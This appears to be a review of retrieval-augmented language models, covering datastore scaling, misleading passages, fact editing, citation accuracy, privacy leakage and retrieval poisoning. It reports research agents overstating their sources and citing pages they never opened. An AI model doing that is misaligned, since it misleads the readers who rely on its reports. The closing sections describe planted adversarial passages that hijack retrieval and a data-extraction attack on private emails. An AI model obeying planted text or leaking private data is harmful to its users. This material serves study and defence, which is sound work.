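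Adding text to a datastore takes far less computation than training on it. The retriever that Shao and colleagues used has 177 million parameters and processes each token once. By the usual rule of thumb, processing a token takes two operations per parameter, while training on it takes six. Indexing a token therefore takes about 1/120 as much computation as training a 7-billion-parameter model on it. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) points out that, beyond this preparation, a full comparison would also include storage, updates and serving every query. MassiveDS needs more than 12 terabytes of memory to answer quickly.

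Its successor, CompactDS, needs about half a terabyte. Lyu, Duan and colleagues built it by filtering out most of the web text and adding textbooks and mathematics (*Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, 2025). They tested it with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on exams that need reasoning as well as facts.

| Test | 8B alone | 8B with CompactDS | 70B alone | 70B with CompactDS |
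|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (harder exam questions in 14 subjects) | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| GPQA physics (graduate level) | 26.7 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| Average over all tests | 48.3 | 55.1 | 68.8 | 71.2 |

The datastore closed about three quarters of the gap between the two models on MMLU Pro, a third on MATH and almost none in physics. The 70B model was also a newer release, so size does not explain the whole gap. Better retrieval could help much more. When Lyu and colleagues used the correct answers to pick the three most helpful passages out of 100, the 8B model averaged 71.2 on the multiple-choice exams other than GPQA, slightly above the 70B model's 70.1 without retrieval. No real system has the answers in advance, so this is an upper limit.

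A fairer test gives both models a datastore. Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Less LLM, More Documents*, using five Qwen3 models and up to 264 million web pages, divided into 12 equal parts. On Natural Questions, the 4B model with two parts gave the exact answer 32.3% of the time, compared with 30.2% for the 8B model with one. Doubling the collection helped about as much as moving up one model size. But more documents could not make up for a gap of several sizes, as the 0.6B model scored 25.1% with all 12 parts, while the 14B model scored 32.5% with one.

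Most of the benefit comes from the first documents added. In the same experiment, the first part fixed 16% to 21% of the questions a model had got wrong without retrieval, and the second fixed only another 3% to 4%. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and varied the training text and datastore separately. A datastore with one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain they observed. Shao and colleagues had seen no clear leveling off, but they plotted datastore size on a logarithmic scale, where a steady rise means each further gain takes many times more text. In their tests, Wikipedia alone, a small, well-chosen collection, gave the full gain on Natural Questions and about two thirds of it on TriviaQA.

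Singh and colleagues also found that retrieval provided 72% to 92% of its benefit when the datastore contained only text from the model's own training. A model can therefore need retrieval even for facts it was trained on. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a Llama 3.1 model would have needed 3.56 times as much training computation to match, without retrieval, the MMLU score it achieved with retrieval, though its training data probably included much of the retrieved text.

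These results only partly support the hope expressed in the tutorial. A small model with a datastore can match a somewhat larger one at recalling facts, but a much larger model still does better on questions that need reasoning, and it can use a datastore too. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) reports a similar conclusion about answering questions from research papers.

### Passages that mislead

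A passage can be close to the question and still not answer it. For the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", a retriever may return a passage with the birth date of Lincoln's son Robert. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly such passages tempt a model to answer. They gave the model a question *q* and an irrelevant passage *p*, and told it to answer from the passage or to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer was not there. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to decline:

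$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

The team took questions from four standard sets, including Natural Questions and PopQA, and searched Wikipedia with a dense retriever. They discarded every passage that contained or implied the correct answer, then measured how the remaining passages affected seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write misleading passages, including some that mention a wrong answer only to deny it.

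Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down. Reranking the results with a slower model made the irrelevant passages at the top even more distracting. A better retriever returns fewer irrelevant passages, but those it does return look more like real answers. They resemble the hard negatives used to train DPR, except that they also mislead the model that writes the answer. The more distracting a passage was, the more it lowered accuracy, even when the prompt also contained the right passage. However, models that Amiraz and colleagues trained on very distracting passages were up to 7.5% more accurate than models trained on ordinary search results.

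Retrieval may harm small models most. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model answered 18.5% of the questions correctly without retrieval. With dense retrieval, it got 51.2% of those questions wrong and 8.0% of the others right. The others were more than four times as numerous, so the net loss was only 2.9 percentage points. Even when given a passage that contained the answer, the model correctly answered at most 14.6% of the questions it had missed without retrieval. This is surprisingly low, and it conflicts with the clear gains that Ning and colleagues found for even smaller models. The scoring accepted only exact matches, which may have penalized answers with extra words, so the result probably reflects this particular setup as much as small models in general.

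Retrieval can also return passages that are relevant but incomplete. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that all the models it tested often gave a false answer in such cases instead of declining, though they also answered many questions correctly. Some off-topic documents can improve answers, according to the literature review in *MUDDLE* (2026).

Larger datastores contain more passages that are similar but wrong. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) expanded a company's collection from 1,144 to 511,959 documents while keeping the same 500 questions. The best search method changed as the collection grew, and BM25 performed best at the largest sizes. A test on a small collection may therefore favor the wrong method for a large one.

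### How often current models guess

Leading models still answer many questions when they do not know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of what models can recall without searching. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). In its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

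The rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all questions. If a model with a rate of 59% answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, it would give about 24 false answers and decline to answer the other 16. The wide range of rates suggests that developers can reduce guessing without retrieval, by training models to admit what they do not know.

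These figures cannot show how much search would help. Search greatly raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on hard-to-find facts in the SLIM experiments, but that score counts only correct answers, so it does not separate false answers from refusals. Search should prevent some guesses by supplying the missing fact, but a model that tends to guess may still guess when the search finds nothing useful, as *Sufficient Context* found with older models.

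### Replacing the datastore

An operator updates a datastore by deleting the old document, encoding the new one and adding it to the index. This takes one pass through a small encoder and leaves the language model unchanged. Inside a model, a fact isn't stored in a single place where a developer can look it up and replace it, and training on the new fact can disturb others. Retraining from scratch avoids this but repeats the whole expensive process. Updating a datastore can also be difficult because other documents may repeat the old fact.

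Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Atlas*, tested what happens when the whole datastore changes. Atlas is a retrieval-based model with 11 billion parameters. The team collected questions whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020, such as which football club Theo Walcott played for (Arsenal, then Everton). They trained Atlas on 248 of these questions with the 2017 answers and tested it on 806 others. With a copy of Wikipedia from 2017, it gave the 2017 answer 57.7% of the time. When they swapped in a 2020 copy without retraining, it gave the 2020 answer 53.1% of the time. T5, a parametric model of the same size, gave the 2017 answer only 12.1% of the time and the 2020 answer 2.9% of the time.

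The swap worked well but not perfectly. Atlas still gave the 2017 answer to 10.2% of the questions, either because the newer Wikipedia also mentioned the old fact or because the model had learned it during training. A newer datastore is not always better. On Natural Questions, a set of questions Google users asked around 2018, Atlas scored 64.0% with Wikipedia from December 2018 and 59.6% with the version from December 2021. One of the questions is when Ireland last beat England at Twickenham. The expected answer is 2018, but Ireland won there again in 2022. A system therefore needs to account for the date a question refers to, and *It's About Time* (2024) notes that Atlas and similar models did not.

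### Editing facts inside a model

Some researchers have tried to change individual facts in a model's parameters without retraining it. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which Chen co-authored, tested whether such edits also change the answers that depend on the edited fact. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty. Questions like this are called multi-hop because answering them takes two or more connected facts. One part of MQuAKE uses invented changes. The other has 1,868 cases, each based on a real change recorded in Wikidata between 2021 and 2023, and many cases can share the same change.

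The best methods could insert the facts but not make the model use them. MEMIT, which rewrites parameters in several layers, got GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to recall 96.2% of the invented facts. Yet the edited model answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly, whereas the original had answered 40.5% according to the old facts. Asking the edited model to reason step by step raised its score only to 11.8%. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the edits hard-code a response instead of becoming part of what the model knows.

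Their alternative, MeLLo, leaves the model unchanged and stores the new facts as sentences in a searchable memory. The model splits a question into smaller ones and answers the first from its parameters. A retriever finds the stored sentence closest to that smaller question, and the model changes its answer if the sentence contradicts it. The model then moves on to the next smaller question. The table shows accuracy on multi-hop questions when the system receives the edits for one case at a time or for all cases at once. MEND is another method that edits parameters.

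| Method and model | Invented facts, one case | Invented facts, 3,000 cases | Real changes, one case | Real changes, 1,868 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 11.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| MEND, GPT-J | 11.7 | 6.1 | 38.2 | 4.6 |
| MeLLo, GPT-J | 38.9 | 14.2 | 85.9 | 30.7 |
| MeLLo, GPT-3.5 | 52.1 | 30.9 | 91.1 | 85.5 |

MeLLo did much better than the parameter edits, and it worked better with a stronger model. Its accuracy fell as the memory grew, since the retriever had more sentences to choose from.

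*DeepEdit* (2024) found that 998 of the 3,000 reference answers in the original benchmark's invented-facts test became wrong when all the edits were active together, because an edit for one question changed the answer to another. Zhong and colleagues corrected the set in September 2024 and revised their paper. The figures above come from the revised version. Parameter editing may work better on newer models, but there is little evidence, and *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) still used GPT-J, an older model.

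### Teaching new facts through training

Another option is to train a finished model further on new facts. Howard Chen, Geng and colleagues, including Danqi Chen, studied the effect of doing this repeatedly in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024). They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 2,000 trivia facts it did not know until it recalled all of them, then trained it on a different set of facts. Its recall of the first set fell to 39.8% on average, and to 4.3% with the most harmful second set. When the second round of training used chat, code or mathematics instead, recall averaged 57.9%.

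A simplified formula shows why this happens. Let *L*_A be the model's error on the old facts and *L*_B its error on the new ones. Training moves the parameters from θ_A to θ_B in a step of size η, and the error on the old facts changes by about

$$L_A(\theta_B)-L_A(\theta_A)\;\approx\;-\eta\,\nabla L_B(\theta_A)^{\top}\nabla L_A(\theta_A)$$

Each gradient ∇*L* points in the direction that increases that error fastest. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, and learning the new facts makes the model worse at the old ones. The formula is only a rough guide, because a model that recalls the old facts perfectly has almost no gradient for them.

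Repeating a tenth of the old facts during the second round did not bring recall above 60%. REMIX, a method that mixes random word sequences into the first round and general text into the second, raised average recall of the trivia facts to 88.9%, but it triples the amount of training text. Another model, Mistral 7B, forgot much less to begin with, and REMIX lowered its recall of the trivia facts from 83.2% to 80.5%.

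A model could also recall a fact without being able to use it. In a test with made-up codes, a model trained with REMIX chose the right one of two memorized values at most 11.2% of the time after learning further facts. The MQuAKE result was similar, although the training method was different. Both results support storing facts that change in a datastore, at least for models of this size.

### When the model and the text disagree

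A current datastore helps only if the model uses the text retrieved from it. Mallen and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Longpre and colleagues (2021) and Hung-Ting Chen and colleagues (2022), which found that retrieval-based models can ignore this text and answer from memory.

Training a model to always rely on the text would not solve this. In the 10% of PopQA cases where retrieval turned a correct answer into a wrong one, GPT-3 would have done better to ignore the paragraph. But after a change of prime minister, a model should rely on the new document rather than its memory. To choose correctly, it needs to assess whether the passage answers the question, how reliable the source is and whether the fact could have changed since training.

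Voting rules are a good example because they change often and a wrong answer can keep someone from voting. For the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, testers asked seven chatbots about voting before the November 2026 US midterm elections. NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026). In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Claude's developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

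The test shows that widely used chatbots still gave voters outdated or false information in late 2026. It can't show whether retrieval made the answers better or worse, because it did not compare the same chatbots with and without search. A chatbot could give a wrong answer because it did not search, found an old page, or misread the right page, and each problem would need a different fix.

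## Whether answers can be traced to sources and the datastore protected

Advocates of retrieval-based models also say that readers can check answers against their sources and that the datastore's owner controls its contents. But a model can cite a passage that does not support its sentence, and a datastore can leak private text or contain passages planted to cause wrong answers.

### Scoring citations

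Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE, the first reproducible benchmark that scores citations automatically. Chen is one of the four authors. ALCE has 1,000 questions from each of three existing sets:

- ASQA has ambiguous questions, such as when the US broke away from England, which could mean the declaration of independence or the peace treaty.
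- QAMPARI has questions with a list as the answer, such as which films Gong Li appeared in.
- ELI5 has questions from a Reddit forum, mostly about how or why something happens.

For ASQA and QAMPARI, systems search the same edition of Wikipedia that DPR used. For ELI5 they search 899 million passages from the web.

Each answer gets scores for fluency, correctness and citation quality. Correctness depends on how many expected answers or key claims it contains. Using all three scores makes cheating harder. A system that copies the top search result and cites it gets almost perfect citation scores, but the copied passage is too long to score well on fluency. If the system copies only the first two sentences, the answer covers too little to score well on correctness.

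A separate model judges the citations. Let φ(*P*, *s*) be 1 if it decides that the passages *P* together support the whole sentence *s*, and 0 if not. A sentence that cites the passages *C* has a citation recall of 1 if

$$C\neq\varnothing\quad\text{and}\quad\phi(C,s)=1$$

and 0 otherwise. The recall of an answer is the average over its sentences. Citation precision is the share of citations that count as useful. If a sentence has a recall of 0, none of its citations count. If it has a recall of 1, every citation counts except the irrelevant ones. A cited passage *c* is irrelevant if

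$$\phi(\{c\},s)=0\quad\text{and}\quad\phi(C\setminus\{c\},s)=1$$

That is, *c* does not support the sentence by itself, and the other passages support it without *c*.

Suppose a system writes "The US declared independence in 1776 and Britain recognized it in 1783" and cites three passages. Passage A covers the declaration, B covers the peace treaty, and C describes a battle. Together they support the sentence, so its recall is 1. Neither A nor B is enough alone, but both count as relevant because removing either would leave the sentence unsupported. C is irrelevant because A and B support the sentence without it, so precision is two thirds. Without B, recall and precision would both be 0.

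Gao and colleagues compared these scores with human judgments and found substantial agreement on recall and moderate agreement on precision. The judging model cannot detect partial support, which lowers the precision scores somewhat.

The table shows ChatGPT's 2023 results in two setups. In one, it received five retrieved passages and cited them as it wrote. In the other, it answered without retrieved passages, and a retriever then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence.

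| Question set | Correctness with passages | Correctness from memory | Citation recall with passages | Citation recall with sources attached afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 40.4 | 38.3 | 73.6 | 26.7 |
| QAMPARI | 20.8 | 32.9 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| ELI5 | 12.0 | 18.6 | 51.1 | 15.5 |

Retrieval made answers much easier to check but hardly more correct. It lowered the correctness score on QAMPARI and ELI5, partly because irrelevant passages distracted the model. On ELI5, about half of what the best models wrote still lacked full support.

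The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of citing while writing. Attaching one passage per sentence is a crude method, and many correct sentences written from memory did not resemble any of the 100 candidate passages. A more thorough search might have found support for some of them. Retrieving with DPR also led to worse answers and citations than retrieving with GTR, a newer dense retriever.

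### Citations in current systems

Links in AI-written reports now usually work, but the linked pages often do not support the claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. The researchers then fetched each cited page and had a language model compare it with the claim.

| Model | Link works (%) | Page is on topic (%) | Page supports the claim (%) |
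|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

More searching made the citations worse. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scoring may be too harsh, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover.

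Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. Accuracy also depends on how a system uses a model. In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues found in *DeepTRACE* that 31.4% of GPT-5's citations were accurate in ordinary web search and 79.1% in its deep research mode.

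Some systems find evidence but fail to cite it in the final report. Deep research systems often divide the work among several agents, and a main agent, the orchestrator, writes the report from their notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in three leading open systems. Citation recall was 58.7% for NVIDIA's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which uses a much smaller model. In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. Most of these were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source listed in the notes, but almost a third were statements that the notes did not support.

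AI-Q's excerpts from single pages were much more reliable than the notes. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator the excerpts instead of the notes, and citation recall on a larger set of 50 questions rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information worked equally well. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

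A report can also overstate what its sources found. One report said that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem, but its sources showed only that the method can reduce it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, compared the main conclusions of AI-written reports with everything in the cited documents. On one set of research questions, their judging model rated conclusions as materially overstated in 27% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of such ratings, so the true shares may be lower.

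One cause is that agents cite pages they have not opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, they relied on the short extracts in the search results, which often leave out a study's limitations. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

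### Writing only what the sources contain

To cite sources accurately, a model must be able to write from given material without adding to it. He, Yen and colleagues, including Chen, tested this skill in isolation in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025). They gave models a list of short factual claims and asked for a text that included all of them and no others. GPT-4o, the best existing model in the test, did this perfectly only 27.9% of the time.

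He et al. describe this result as hallucination in more than 70% of outputs. That is misleading, because a text also failed if it left out a claim. In two other tasks, where the models were allowed to omit claims, 32.3% of GPT-4o's texts contained at least one unsupported claim, even though the model had been given all the material it needed.

For training, the team removed some claims from a list, had a model write a new text from the shorter list, and then taught it to prefer whichever text matched the list it was given. Training that started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 raised the share of supported claims from 73.6% to 93.3% in the tasks that allowed omissions. When the trained model answered ASQA questions from retrieved passages, its correctness score rose from 52.5 to 61.5. Staying close to the source can therefore make answers more accurate as well as easier to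 check.

### Whether the model used what it cites

A citation can support a sentence even if the model did not use the cited passage. For example, a model may know from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, write that, and then cite a retrieved passage that agrees. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization. They consider a citation faithful only if the passage supports the statement and influenced the model to write it. ALCE's scores cannot be used to tell whether a citation is faithful, because the finished answer looks the same either way.

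Their experiment used Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations. They took a short phrase that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. The phrase stated no fact there, so it gave the model no reason to cite that document. They then asked the same question again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was random, 57% when the model had identified it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The model seems to have chosen many citations by matching words.

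The experiment does not support the claim in the paper's summary that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is how often the model cited a document altered to draw a citation, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The test also covered only one model, which first writes an answer without citations and then a version with them, a procedure that may encourage post-rationalization. Still, the objection is sound, because a supporting citation lets a reader check a statement but does not explain why the model made it.

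Some built-in designs avoid part of this problem. In kNN-LM, the datastore's prediction is a weighted sum over stored entries, so a developer can calculate how much each entry added to a word's probability. The rest of the prediction comes from the model's parameters and can't be traced to sources.

### Tracing answers to training text

An answer can also be connected to documents without retrieval. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's training data for phrases that appear word for word in its answer. The tool was built for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all their training data. For the largest of these models, the data amounts to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

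OLMoTrace can search this much text in seconds because it sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, which puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. For each position in the answer, the system looks up where the text from there onward would belong in this order. The longest match must begin at one of the two neighboring positions in that order. The system then discards matches that lie inside longer ones and keeps those made up of the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. Finally, it fetches up to ten documents for each match and uses BM25 to rank them by relevance. Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

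This works for a parametric model and does not change its answers, but the result is not a citation. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document may not have caused the model's answer and should not count as evidence for it. A phrase can appear in a document that denies the claim, or in thousands of documents. Small changes in wording also break the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for longer code snippets with renamed variables. The method also requires access to the full training data, which most leading developers keep secret.

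### Private text in a datastore

The tutorial suggested that private text might be safer in a datastore than in a model's parameters. Borgeaud and colleagues had made a similar suggestion for RETRO, but warned that a model with access to a text can copy it directly. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), a Princeton group that included Chen, tested the idea with kNN-LM in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*. They used GPT-2 as the language model and about 500,000 Enron emails as the private text, and assumed that outsiders could send requests to the system but not look inside it. The table shows how well each setup predicted the emails and how much private text the team recovered.

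| Setup | Perplexity on the emails | Phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses recovered | Attempts that closely matched a real email (out of 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Model trained on the emails | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| Public model with the emails in its datastore | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Model trained on the emails, with the emails in its datastore | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

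Huang and colleagues conclude that a private datastore leaks more than a model trained on the same text. Their results support this for personal details but not for whole emails, and both differences are small. The results show more clearly that moving private text into a datastore did not protect it from people who could use the system. Deleting the emails from the datastore should still stop the leak, because the public model leaked nothing without them.

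Removing phone numbers, email addresses and web addresses from the datastore stopped them from leaking, but only if the part of the model that encodes the user's request had not been trained on them. This caused little loss of performance. Other private text is harder to protect because a program cannot easily recognize it. Mixing in public text reduced the risk only modestly.

The study used a small, old model and one collection of emails, and the team cautions that the results may not apply to designs such as RETRO and Atlas. It also left out systems that only the data's owner can use, such as a program that completes a person's emails by searching their mailbox. The privacy argument is much stronger for these systems because outsiders can't send them requests.

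### Planted passages

A datastore is also harder to control when outsiders can add text to it, as they can with any system that searches the web. An answer that repeats a false passage can get perfect citation scores, because these measure whether the source supports the statement, not whether the source is true.

Chen co-authored *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), which examined how easily planted passages reach the top of a dense retriever's results. Retrievers trained on labeled questions, including DPR, were harder to attack than others, but up to 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, were still enough for a success rate above 50%. The same passages worked in other collections, such as financial documents and online forums, and for questions the attacker had not seen. An operator therefore cannot rely on a datastore's size to protect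 it from a few planted passages.

A passage that reaches the top results can then determine the answer, even if no attacker planted it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which Chen also co-authored, mentions that Google's AI Overviews once suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable web pages. The paper's defense, RobustRAG, divides the retrieved passages into small groups, and the model answers the question separately from each group. In one version, the system counts how many of these answers contain each keyword, drops the rare keywords, and has the model write a final answer from the rest.

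Suppose there are ten passages, each in its own group, and an attacker replaces one. The correct keyword can lose at most one vote, and a false one can gain at most one. The team can therefore calculate the worst outcome for each question without imagining every attack. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, it guaranteed a correct answer whatever a single planted passage contained, while ordinary RAG could guarantee none. It cut the success rate of known types of attack from more than 90% to about 10%.

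The guarantee holds only if good passages outnumber planted ones. It is therefore weakest for obscure facts, which few documents mention and for which models need retrieval most. Keeping passages apart probably makes it harder to answer questions that require combining several sources. In the keyword version, the model writes its final answer without access to the passages, so the system has to add any citations afterward.
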